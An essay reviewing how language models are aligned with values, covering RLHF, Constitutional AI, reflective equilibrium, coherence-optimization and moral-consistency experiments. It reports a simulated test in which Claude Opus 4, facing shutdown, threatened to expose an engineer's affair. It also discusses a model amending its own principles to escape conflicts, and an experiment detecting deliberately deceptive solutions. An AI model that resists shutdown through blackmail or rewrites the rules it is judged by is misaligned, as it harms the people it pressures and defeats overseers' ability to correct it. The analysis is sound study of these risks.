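A common way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. The developer first trains the language model on good answers that people have written. Next, people rank different answers to the same question, and the developer uses their rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

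The reward model turns preferences into numbers. If it gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Suppose A confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine, B states the right dose more cautiously, and nine out of ten raters prefer A. The scores fit these ratings best when *a* exceeds *b* by ln 9 (about 2.2), because the formula then gives 0.9.

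The last phase of training amplifies the mistake. Training rewards the language model with the score of its answer minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour, where a number β sets the size of the penalty. In the usual version of this calculation, perfectly successful training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((*a* − *b*)/β). If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and β is 0.5, the odds become 9² to 1, or 81 to 1. Nine in ten raters preferred the wrong dose, but the chatbot would then give it rather than the right one about 99 per cent of the time.

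A pharmacist could have corrected the error while people were still rating answers. Once the developer freezes the ratings, it judges the reward model by how well it predicts them, so a reward model that gave the right dose a higher score would look less accurate. The last phase uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't provide evidence against the ratings either.

The developer can still collect more ratings and train again. Yi and colleagues mention a method that updates both the reward model and the language model every week. New ratings might outweigh the old ones, but only if the new raters know more about medicine. Nobody goes back to the first raters, tells them about the dose and asks whether they want to change their minds.

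Principles have some influence on this process, because raters often work from written guidelines. Yi and colleagues warn of the "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which the people who rate answers or write the guidelines decide what the model values. A bad guideline produces bad ratings, which then seem to confirm the guideline.

### Principles first

In 2022, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced a different method, called Constitutional AI. It starts from a written set of principles called a constitution. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) describes how the language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using the constitution and rewrites it. Then a model that follows the constitution compares answers in place of human raters, and the developer trains the language model on those comparisons.

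Although this protects the training from careless raters, a carelessly written principle can still distort it. Suppose the constitution says, without exceptions, that parents may decide which medical treatments their child receives. When a doctor asks about the boy who needs a blood transfusion, the comparison will favour the answer that tells her to respect his parents' refusal. Most people would judge that answer wrong, but their judgement plays no part in the process, so it can't show that the principle needs an exception.

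In the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues, a person alternates between fitting her theory to her commitments and fitting her commitments to her theory. Training a reward model resembles using only the first rule, because the scores have to fit fixed ratings. Constitutional AI makes the opposite mistake and resembles using only the second. Someone who used only one rule would stop after a single step, without ever revising her starting commitments (under the first rule) or her starting theory (under the second).

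The developer can reconsider a constitution between rounds of training. Anthropic published a new one in January 2026. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that it builds on an earlier version and runs to more than 20,000 words. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and that "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior". People deciding whether to change a constitution can use reflective equilibrium even if the training doesn't.

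In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that training is more likely to produce good values if the reasons behind its intentions are explained. Reasons also make a principle easier to revise. If a constitution says that parents decide because they usually know what is good for their child, a reader can see why the rule shouldn't cover a refusal that will kill him. A language model trained on the reason as well as the rule might make this exception without an amendment, but that would be a sensible interpretation of the principle rather than a revision of it.

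### Ten ratings and one principle

An invented example shows what mutual revision could add. A developer is training a chatbot to answer questions about pets, on the principle that a fuller answer is better than a shorter one. A rater compares a full and a short answer to each of ten questions and prefers the full answer nine times.

The tenth question comes from a man whose dog died last night. He asks whether it would have lived if he had taken it to the vet a day earlier. The full answer is that it probably would have, with an account of how the disease progressed. The rater prefers the short answer, that nothing could have been done, even though it is false.

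Suppose the developer keeps the ratings fixed and the reward model can measure only an answer's length. The model will fit the ratings best by giving full answers a 0.9 probability of being preferred. The tenth rating will have little effect on the chatbot, which will give grieving owners the full account.

A more flexible reward model could also take the owner's grief into account. It might then fit all ten ratings by giving high scores to comforting answers whenever an animal has died, even if they are false. This would be dangerous if a woman asked whether the lilies in her kitchen could have killed one of her two cats. Lilies are very poisonous to cats, but the model would give a high score to the comforting answer that the lilies had nothing to do with it, which could put her other cat at risk.

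The same ten ratings can therefore lead to needless cruelty or to a dangerous lie, depending on which features the reward model registers. The rater wanted neither, but she had only two answers to choose from. She disliked how the full answer dwelt on the man's mistake and didn't know the short one was false.

With mutual revision, the developer would re-examine both the tenth rating and the principle because they conflict. The developer tells the rater that the short answer is false, and she withdraws her rating. She still thinks the full answer is cruel, so the principle needs to change as well. In the amended principle, answers must be true and must include whatever the owner needs to make a decision, but should leave out painful details that the owner neither needs nor asked for.

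Someone then writes a third answer, which tells the man that an earlier visit might have helped, but that the first signs are easy to miss and many owners would have waited. The rater prefers this to both original answers.

The developer also has to apply the amended principle to the other nine questions. In one of them, an owner asked how to get an old cat with kidney disease to swallow a tablet. The rater had preferred the full answer, which also explained how the disease usually ends. After rereading it with the amended principle in mind, she changes her rating. Eight of the ten ratings stay the same, one is reversed, and a new comparison replaces the tenth. The amended principle also gives the right result for the woman with the lilies, because she needs the truth to protect her other cat.

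The rating that the rater reversed had fitted the original principle, so a developer who looked only for conflicts with that principle would have missed it. The developer would have had to review old ratings again after changing the principle to find it.

Mutual revision takes much more work than freezing the ratings. Yi and colleagues estimate that a typical project uses tens of thousands of items of human feedback, too many for a developer to discuss each one with the person who gave it. A rater might also agree with any principle her employer shows her. The developer could reduce this risk by asking other raters about the disputed answers before they have seen the amendment.

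### Combining values from above and below

Yi and colleagues proposed Equilibrium Alignment, which uses both principles and human feedback and bases its training method on Rawls. The developer gives the model a list of widely accepted ethical values, which stop it from learning prejudice or abuse from its users. The model also infers the values that best explain how people judge its answers, and these let it adapt to different cultures and situations.

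For example, users in one country may prefer formal answers and users in another informal ones. The model can learn this from feedback without anyone writing a principle about it. If users in one country also reward insults against a minority, the listed value of fairness should prevent the model from learning to produce them.

It's less clear what happens when the feedback is right and the list is wrong. Yi and colleagues give the listed values high priority and compare them to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which his fictional robots have to obey. Feedback can then affect how the model applies a value in a particular place, but it can't easily show that the value is mistaken. Elsewhere, they say that people should keep revising the general ethical framework as they observe AI's effects on society, but that revision would happen outside the training method.

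Yi and colleagues published only a conceptual outline, without an experiment. They distinguished judging an action correctly from acting well, a difference any such system would have to take into account. A model may give the standard answer to a moral question and then violate the value behind that answer while writing a story or analysing a problem. If a developer compares only the model's stated judgements with its principles, the two may fit perfectly even though the model's behaviour conflicts with those principles.

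### Making the constitution revisable

Brophy argues that developers have already arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium without meaning to. He matches each part of the method to parts of the training process:

| Part of wide reflective equilibrium | What Brophy compares it to |
| --- | --- |
| Initial judgements | Unfiltered text from books and the internet, and users' unprompted reactions |
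| Considered judgements | People's rankings of answers, hand-picked examples and first drafts of constitutional principles |
| Principles | The principles in a constitution, the aims of reward models and the regular behaviour of the trained model |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and psychology, but also constitutions, reward models and a chatbot's standing instructions |
| Going back and forth | Repeated rounds of feedback and training |

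The comparison is helpful where it treats rankings as filtered judgements that may still need revision. It is weaker where it counts constitutions and reward models as both principles and background theories. Daniels wanted background theories to have independent support so that they could be used to test principles. A constitution can't be used to test itself, and Brophy admits that it is a set of instructions from the designers, not an independently supported theory. Psychology and law are better candidates for background theories, but a developer has to include them deliberately.

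Brophy's main criticism of Constitutional AI is that its principles may stay fixed whatever happens in particular cases. He proposes a cycle for revising them. The developer drafts a constitution from expert advice, public consultation and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People with different backgrounds then judge how an AI should behave in specific situations. The developer compares their judgements and the draft with ethical theories, legal standards and research on bias, and revises the judgements or the draft, whichever seems mistaken. Once the system is in use, surprising answers can lead the developer to reconsider the constitution.

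Brophy suggests using a coherence score to find conflicts in a large system. Software would check whether the model's answers contradict its principles or the ethical theories behind them. If contradictions persisted, people would review the constitution and decide whether to amend it.

A score like this could help the developer find a conflict, but not decide which side of it to change. In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a simulation where an engineer was about to shut it down, and in some runs the model threatened to expose the engineer's affair. Brophy describes this as a disequilibrium between the principles and the model's behaviour. Here the developer should change the behaviour rather than add an exception to the principle against blackmail. In the transfusion case, the conflict is a reason to change the principle, yet both conflicts might produce the same score.

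Brophy also calls the score a possible "moral loss function", a quantity that training could reduce directly. This would be risky because a model could avoid contradictions by giving answers too vague to conflict with anything, and a coherent set of terrible views would also score well. Brophy warns that turning moral theories into scores may oversimplify them. A developer would do better to use the score to choose cases for human review than to train on it.

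### Asking people to reflect before the ratings freeze

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built and tested a system in which people reconsider their judgements before a reward model learns them. They drew on research on designing computer systems that help people reflect. Their system does several of the things reflective equilibrium requires.

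In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker move around a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. The worker could pick apples or collect rubbish. Each participant judged whether the worker behaved respectfully. The system began with a few examples that differed as much as possible, and asked for a short explanation of each judgement.

A language model then proposed the rule the participant seemed to be following. It might suggest that she cared whether the worker stayed in its own orchard. It also listed other things she could consider, such as whether the worker took its neighbours' apples. She could accept or correct the proposed rule, and go back to the examples if her view had changed. The system then asked her about an example it could not classify with confidence, and put everything she had said into the reward model's instructions.

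Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 new examples, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of them to test the reward models. They compared the full system with a version that had only each participant's first explanations. In the second study, nine people used the system to decide whom a self-driving car should spare in cases from the Moral Machine.

| Result | Respectful farm worker | Self-driving car |
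| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Correct with the full system | 68% | 65% |
| Correct with first explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person, after 30 labelled examples | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, after 30 labelled examples per person | 48% | 77% |
| Participants who went back to the first examples | 7 | 1 |

The percentages for the farm worker give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50.

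The full system did better than the first explanations in both studies, though the second result is uncertain because that study had only nine participants. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that structured reflection helps. It probably does, but the full system also had more information, including which features the participant had confirmed and her explanation of an extra example chosen because it was hard to classify. Some of the improvement may have come from this information without any reflection.

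The order of the tasks also matters, because participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so the simpler version had to predict their later judgements from earlier ones. In interviews, several participants said that the examples and the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If someone began to care about stolen apples because the system had mentioned them, a reward model given that suggestion would predict her labels better. That is an advantage if her new view is an improvement, but the study provides no way to distinguish an improvement from the effect of a leading question.

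Most participants didn't return to their first examples, and each person could do so only once. The conversation took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. That is enough time to notice a missing consideration, but not to work out what respect requires. The reward model then fixed the participant's judgements as they stood at the end of the conversation. Blair and colleagues did not train the farm worker with any of these reward models, so nobody knows whether participants would have approved of the resulting behaviour. They suggest alternating between training an agent and asking for feedback on it, which would let people revise their judgements when they saw the consequences.

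The system asks further questions about examples where the reward model's two possible labels are almost equally likely. This uses the participant's time well, but it won't uncover mistakes where the model is confident. In the pet example, the rating for the cat with kidney disease agreed with eight others and with the principle, so a system that asked only about uncertain cases would not have asked about it.

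### Letting a machine finish the reflection

People have little time to revise their principles and judgements against each other, so one might ask a machine to work out where their reflection would end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed something like this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) summarises it as an agent that tries to extrapolate human morality under a process of idealization. Roughly, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would act on those wishes where people agree.

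If people in 1800 had built a machine that followed their actual values, it might have helped to preserve slavery, whereas one that followed the values they would have reached after more thought might have helped to end it. But nobody can check a prediction of what those values would be, because the people who would have done the thinking don't exist. The designers also have to decide what counts as thinking better. For example, someone who believes that prayer reveals moral truth will want the imagined people to pray.

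Someone looking for reflective equilibrium stops when her morality is perfectly consistent and she no longer wants to change it. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post about how to build AI that is safe and good for people, Stuart Armstrong raises the problem that this process defines its own success, as do AI systems that alter themselves to get the maximum reward. If the process starts with an error, it may settle on a bad result and still meet its own standard for having finished.

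He adds that a lost value seldom comes back. Suppose a machine is extrapolating the views of a woman who cares about people and animals. Early on, it finds that her views would be simpler if she cared only about people, so it drops her concern for animals. None of her remaining values gives her a reason to restore it, so later steps won't correct the mistake. Something milder happened to the man in the formal model who ended up with a single opinion about promises.

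Armstrong mentions several kinds of solution, including making fewer errors in the extrapolation and specifying the right values beforehand, though the second would leave little for reflection to do. The most practical is to work out what bad stopping points have in common and avoid them. For instance, a developer could have people review any step that removes a value altogether. This requires the designers to judge, from outside the process, what a good result looks like.

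A reader of the post replied that consistency under reflection was meant only as a necessary condition, and that many proposed goals for AI fail to meet even that. The reader also said that a search for a stable set of values doesn't have to work by repeated small changes. Both points are correct, but a better search won't help if the standard for a good position is wrong.

Another comment recommended running several extrapolations in parallel. If ten runs from the same starting point ended with ten different moralities, the developer would know not to trust any of them. Agreement would be less informative, since an error in the shared starting point could lead all ten to the same bad result.

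### Who may revise

Brophy says that in his approach, the designers do the reflecting, not the language model. He thinks current models have only outputs, with no beliefs to bring into equilibrium. Someone who disagrees still has to decide whose revisions count.

The developer is the obvious choice because it controls the training and can be held responsible. According to Rozenshtein, the 2026 constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, ahead of the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. But a developer also makes money from its model, and Rawls excluded judgements by people who stand to gain from a particular answer. A company deciding how strongly its chatbot should discourage heavy use stands to gain a lot.

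Users know things the developer doesn't, such as how an answer affected them. They may also have bad reasons for wanting a principle changed. A user who says the rule against explaining how to make explosives is too strict may have found a mistake in it, or may want to make explosives. It therefore makes sense to let users challenge a principle but not change it by themselves.

The language model itself could do much of the searching. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that such models could compare principles, find inconsistent judgements and produce counterexamples. This would help with the tens of thousands of ratings, which are too many for a person to review. He also warns that the models may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains. In the pet example, a model might have reported that the rater's judgement and the principle were both based on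 "compassionate honesty", and nobody would have noticed that one of the answers was false.

Letting the model make the final decision would be more dangerous. If it can amend the principles that the developer uses to judge it, it can remove a conflict by weakening whichever principle it violates. The model's approval of its own constitution is also weak evidence that the constitution is good, because the developer trained the model on it. Askell and colleagues credit "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors. A model may well contribute good arguments to such a text, and people can assess those arguments without giving weight to the model's agreement.

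Jonker and colleagues propose a division of labour for systems that help people make decisions. In their example, a person and a software agent negotiate together with another party, and the person wants the outcome to be fair. Fairness could mean that each side gets a return in proportion to what it put in, that both get about the same, or that the needier side gets more. The agent can calculate how a proposed deal does on each measure and warn the person when something looks wrong. Either can start a discussion about changing the system, but the person makes the final decision. They record the reasons for any change so that someone who later disagrees with it can look them up.

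This arrangement works only if the person considers the agent's warnings. If she receives hundreds a day, she will probably start approving its suggestions without reading them. The agent would then in effect be revising its own principles, even though the developer intended the revision to be mutual.

### A fixed version of open values

A chatbot that talks to millions of people can't change its principles whenever one of them makes a good point. The developer needs to test each version before releasing it, and the tests mean little if the chatbot's values change the next day. Users also need to know what to expect. And if a clever argument could change a principle during a conversation, people with bad intentions would look for one that did.

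The developer can keep the values fixed within each released version and revise them between versions. If a user of the pet chatbot objects to a principle, the chatbot can answer according to the current version and pass the objection on to the developer, who then decides whether to amend the principle for the next version. A person might use the same kind of checkpoint for her own moral views, but many more people rely on the chatbot's.

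*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the 2026 document, raises the question of how and when Anthropic will amend it. A fixed timetable would make changes predictable but might leave a serious mistake in place for months. Brophy suggests a measure that could trigger an earlier review. The developer would compare the reward model's predictions with new ratings from people who try to provoke bad answers. If the gap between them grew, the old ratings or the principles would probably need attention.

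A developer that amends a principle may have thousands of ratings from people who followed the old guidelines, and these are harder to revise than the principle's text. If the developer keeps them all, the next model will learn partly from the rejected principle, but if it discards them all, it loses many good judgements. It therefore needs to know which guidelines each rating was based on, so that it can review the ratings the amendment affects.

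The developer should also repeat the old tests after each amendment. A new principle that helps with grieving pet owners might make the chatbot withhold information from an owner who has to choose between two operations. They won't discover this if they test only the case that prompted the change.

### People who still disagree

Even if a developer does all this well and brings its principles and judgements into equilibrium, many reasonable people will still reject some of them. They can object that they have no reason to think the developer's morality is correct. They can also object that a company has no right to impose its morality on millions of users, even if that morality is correct. More reflection by the developer might answer the first objection, but it can't answer the second.

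Collecting data from more people doesn't avoid the problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that someone has to decide whose behaviour an AI should learn from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Even if the data include everyone's choices, everyone could be mistaken. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory.

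A post called *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* casts doubt on everyone converging on one morality. It recommends that the people who train AI systems use reflective equilibrium to give each system a more coherent version of their own values. The hope is that many different AIs would then cooperate and monitor each other. This would suit people who can train a system themselves or choose between systems with different values, but it would do less for a patient whose hospital has already chosen one for her.

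Blair and colleagues' results suggest that whether each person needs a separate system depends on the subject. The participants used 12 considerations to judge whether the farm worker was respectful, and only one pair of people relied on exactly the same ones. A single neural network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing. So it may make sense to let each person decide what counts as respectful behaviour by her own household robot. People agreed more about the self-driving car, and the shared network was nearly as accurate as networks trained separately for each person.

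Even if people disagree about how a self-driving car should behave, it shouldn't simply follow its passenger's preferences, because they affect pedestrians who never agreed to them. An assistant that follows its user's values also needs limits, because those values may be terrible. Kelly and McGrath's random killer could sincerely endorse an assistant that helped him choose his victims. The limits have to apply to everyone, so people must settle them together, and they will disagree about some of them too.

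The hospital's chatbot still has to say something when a doctor asks about the boy and the transfusion. If it tells her to give the blood, his parents may regard the advice as a grave wrong. A fair procedure for choosing the chatbot's principle won't persuade them that the principle is correct, but it can give them a hearing before the developer adopts it and a way to have it reconsidered afterwards.

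## What experiments show when language models are made consistent

A developer can't test a principle against a chatbot's judgement if that judgement changes with the wording of the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all since superseded) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

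Another model then rewrote each post in eleven ways that kept the central conflict. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The same request three times | 8.3% (at least one of the three differed) |
| Surface details | An extra sentence with no moral relevance | 7.5% |
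| Remarks meant to persuade | Most people say the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | The story retold in the third person | 24.3% |
| Place of the instructions | The same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation first, then verdict | 22.8% |
| No request for a verdict | The story alone, with no instructions | 55.0% |

The last figure is the least reliable, because the models gave free-form advice and another model sorted it into verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 of these answers by hand agreed on only 66.

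In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her very anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. If the narrator adds that the other person has behaved like this before, that is some evidence against them. But the position of the instructions doesn't affect who was at fault.

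Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Four of them changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when only the way of asking changed. They often rechecked their reasoning, but mostly on disputes where their verdicts were unstable anyway, probably because those disputes were hard. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had similarly found that telling philosophers to reflect didn't detectably reduce the effect of the order in which they saw the cases.

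It would be easy to make a model perfectly consistent by having it blame the narrator every time, but it would then be useless as an adviser. Anyone who makes a model more consistent therefore has to show separately that its answers have improved.

### Coherence as a joint probability

Betz and Richardson (2022) made an early attempt to make a language model more consistent, using a self-training procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. They compared the model's contradictions to those that arise when people pool their judgements, as in the vote about the self-driving car, where consistent voters produced inconsistent majority judgements. Their procedure reduced the contradictions and corrected the model's misplaced confidence.

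Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work when nobody tells the model which answers are right. They suggest that the process could end in reflective equilibrium, and hope to support this idea by linking it to accuracy.

They define coherence for a whole list of questions with one answer each. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together:

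χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the probability of an answer given the earlier answers. For a reasoner who follows the laws of probability, the total doesn't depend on the order of the questions, but this is only roughly true of language models.

Their example concerns sauces. Suppose 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70 per cent have mustard or something else on their burgers and ketchup or something else on their fries, with each of the four combinations equally common at 17.5 per cent. A model that chose the sauce for each food separately would never choose mayonnaise, because mustard is more common on burgers and ketchup is more common on fries, at 35 per cent each. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with χ = log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51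 for mustard and ketchup.

Unlike the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues, this measure has no separate theory and no penalty for abandoning the initial answers. The list could include a moral principle, as the answer to a general question such as "When is lying wrong?", but none of the experiments included one.

### Reopening one answer at a time

Nobody can compare every possible list of answers, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling:

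1. Start with an answer to every question.
2. Pick one question at random and set its answer aside.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their current answers, and draw a new answer from the probabilities it gives.
4. Put the new answer on the list and return to step 2.

A number β controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. If the program can get from any list to any other, then in the long run each list comes up in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power β. Suppose a tiny number of people did put mayonnaise on only one of the two foods, so that the program could reach every combination. Mayonnaise for both would then come up about 30 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 68 per cent with β = 4.

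The program can revise any answer for as long as it runs, including answers that earlier rounds left unchanged. It never settles on a final set of answers, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

The program can also get stuck. In the original example, nobody puts mayonnaise on only one food, so a program that starts with mustard and ketchup will never reach mayonnaise for both, because it would have to change both answers at once. The man in the formal model who ended up with a single opinion about promises got stuck in much the same way. The proof of convergence excludes such cases by requiring that a series of single changes, each with a nonzero probability, can lead from any list to any other. Even then, the program may take a very long time to get from one list to another.

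### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about accuracy in the worst case. It concerns a slightly different procedure, in which someone supplies the correct answers to *N* of the questions. The procedure chooses the list with the best accuracy on those questions, minus a penalty:

√[(−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*]

Here P is the probability the model gives to the whole list, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Improbable lists get a larger penalty, which makes the procedure less likely to fit the known answers with a list of unrelated ones.

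The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that holds with probability 1 − δ. This minimum is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample. The theorem doesn't prove this, but it is a reasonable assumption for school arithmetic, where most published answers are right. For ethics, one would have to assume that what people have written on the subject is a good guide to what is right and wrong.

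The theorem also requires δ to be extremely small. Suppose that log₂(1/P) is typically 50 for the correct answers, meaning that writing them down using the model's probabilities takes 50 bits. Then log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than 50, say 500. With 1,000 known answers, the guarantee subtracts √(2 × 500/1,000) = 1 and another term adds back at most 0.1, so the guaranteed accuracy is at most 10 per cent. With 100,000 known answers, the subtraction is only 0.1 and the guarantee becomes useful.

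Qiu and colleagues call the condition on δ a strong assumption, and note that a method with the best guarantee may still do worse than others in ordinary cases. They haven't compared theirs with rival methods. Their sampling program uses no known answers apart from whatever the model learned in training, and they connect it to the theorem only by a conjecture.

### Better answers to arithmetic questions

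The main experiment used a small model with about a billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In each of 100 runs, the model answered 100 problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. To save time, the program changed many answers at once. In the most successful version, it kept a random quarter of the answers as examples in each round and replaced the rest.

Average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. On 200 problems not used in the revision, it rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. This is real improvement, since arithmetic problems have correct answers and the model wasn't given those answers during the revision. But Meta, which made the model, reports 44.4 per cent on the same collection with different prompting, so the revision may mostly have brought out an ability the model already had.

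Accuracy typically peaked about halfway through a run and then fell. The best round of each run averaged 45.9 per cent, but a developer can find that round only by checking the answers against a key, so 35.6 per cent is the fairer figure. In early trials, some runs settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by generating half of the new answers without showing the model the revised ones.

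The program also worked best when it changed the most answers at once, whereas the one in the proof changes one at a time. When each round kept 85 per cent of the answers, accuracy rose by only 2.9 points. That version made about 600 revisions in 40 rounds instead of 3,000, which may explain the smaller gain.

A second experiment tested whether coherence can expose deliberate falsehoods. GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, and a much smaller model scored them. When it scored solutions one by one, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When Qiu and colleagues instead measured how much the solutions in a group raised each other's probability, the honest ones scored higher. A false step can look plausible alone but fit badly with the correct methods used elsewhere. However, GPT-5 had been told to deceive, and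 a model's unintentional mistakes may be harder to detect.

In another of their tests, the answers became more uniform without clearly improving. Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 scientific prompts and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, it was answering the scientific prompts in the same style as the emotional ones. It described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up that showed the effect especially clearly.

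### Why ethics is a harder test

None of these tasks involved moral questions. This matters because correct answers in arithmetic tend to predict each other, while wrong ones usually don't. A model that multiplies correctly in one problem is likely to do so in the next, but careless mistakes follow no pattern.

Moral errors can be much more regular. A man whose views all follow the rule that people like him come first is easy to predict, and his answers would be highly coherent for a model that had learned from such people. If he gave one answer that was generous to a stranger, the program would tend to replace it with one more typical of him.

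Qiu and colleagues argue that what a model has already learned should help it avoid coherent falsehoods. A conspiracy theory, for example, contradicts so much of the training text that it should get a low score. They add that the true answers must fit the model's probabilities better than its average answers do, or the process may still settle on a coherent set of falsehoods. This is close to Brandt's objection that coherence helps only if some of the beliefs were credible to begin with.

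They also suggest that people came to see slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. But a model trained only on what slaveholding societies wrote might more easily limit those rights to some people than condemn slavery. Either change would remove the inconsistency, and which one the model made would depend on its probabilities.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, 28 measured consistency and 10 assessed whether the judgements were reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues recommend relying less on reference answers and more on reasonableness and consistency, because reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Relying more on consistency is risky if a model can become more consistent without judging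 any better.

### Rewarding good arguments

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that a model that argued better would also judge better (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026).

The researchers encoded 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that each encoded dilemma involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. It wrote eight arguments each time, then compared every pair in both orders and chose the better argument. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won most often.

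De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on other people's collections of moral questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
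| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Chose the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much less sensitive to order and much more direct, but no less likely to take the narrator's side. It also accepted the user's assumptions more often and did slightly worse on the fables. These results come from one main training run, so another run might produce somewhat different figures. Two variants of the training, each run once, also made the model less sensitive to order but no less likely to side with the narrator.

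Of these tests, only the fables have clear reference answers. Matching a fable's standard moral is a limited sign of good judgement, and a drop of three points is small. Still, if halving the effect of order had brought a general improvement, the fable score should have risen somewhat.

The title *Consistency Is Not Validity* slightly misdescribes the result about narrators. If a woman and her brother each describe the same quarrel to the model, and each gets the answer that the other was wrong, the two answers contradict each other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count this as a failure of validity, but it is also a failure of consistency. Their training removed about half of one kind of inconsistency and left another almost unchanged, and reflective equilibrium would require removing both.

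The improvement didn't carry over to the model's other role, comparing arguments that people had written. Its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 29.9 per cent of pairs before training and 38.5 per cent afterwards.

Training changed the model's wording more than anything else. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and arguments with more of these words of obligation had tended to win the comparisons. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts does so in the easiest way, by accepting what the user has already assumed. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. When they gave the model four carefully chosen examples instead of training it, changing the order changed its verdict only 2.1 per cent of the time, yet it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases.

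### Repairing answers while the principles stay fixed

In 2025, Ma and colleagues built a system called Reeq that finds and repairs ethically inconsistent suggestions from language models. Removing a contradiction doesn't always improve the advice, though. Suppose a chatbot tells one manager to be honest with an employee about why she didn't get a promotion, and tells another manager in the same position to invent an excuse. The contradiction would disappear if the chatbot advised both to be honest or both to lie. People have to compare the advice before and after a repair to tell whether it has improved.

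A written list of principles can determine which way to revise an answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model receives such a list with the user's question, drafts an answer, criticises the draft using the principles, decides whether to revise it and then gives a final answer. The researchers trained five models to do this, first on examples and then by rewarding revisions that another model judged to be better than the draft. They varied the principles from one question to the next so that the models would learn to apply principles they hadn't seen before.

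The training worked well by its own standard. On new principles, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with untrained models that had the same principles in their instructions. When the instructions also told the untrained models to criticise and revise their drafts, the judge preferred the trained models' answers in 66.8 to 86.9 per cent of comparisons. Human raters checked a sample of the comparisons and preferred the trained model in about 85 per cent, somewhat less often than the judge model did. Clear violations of the principles also became rarer.

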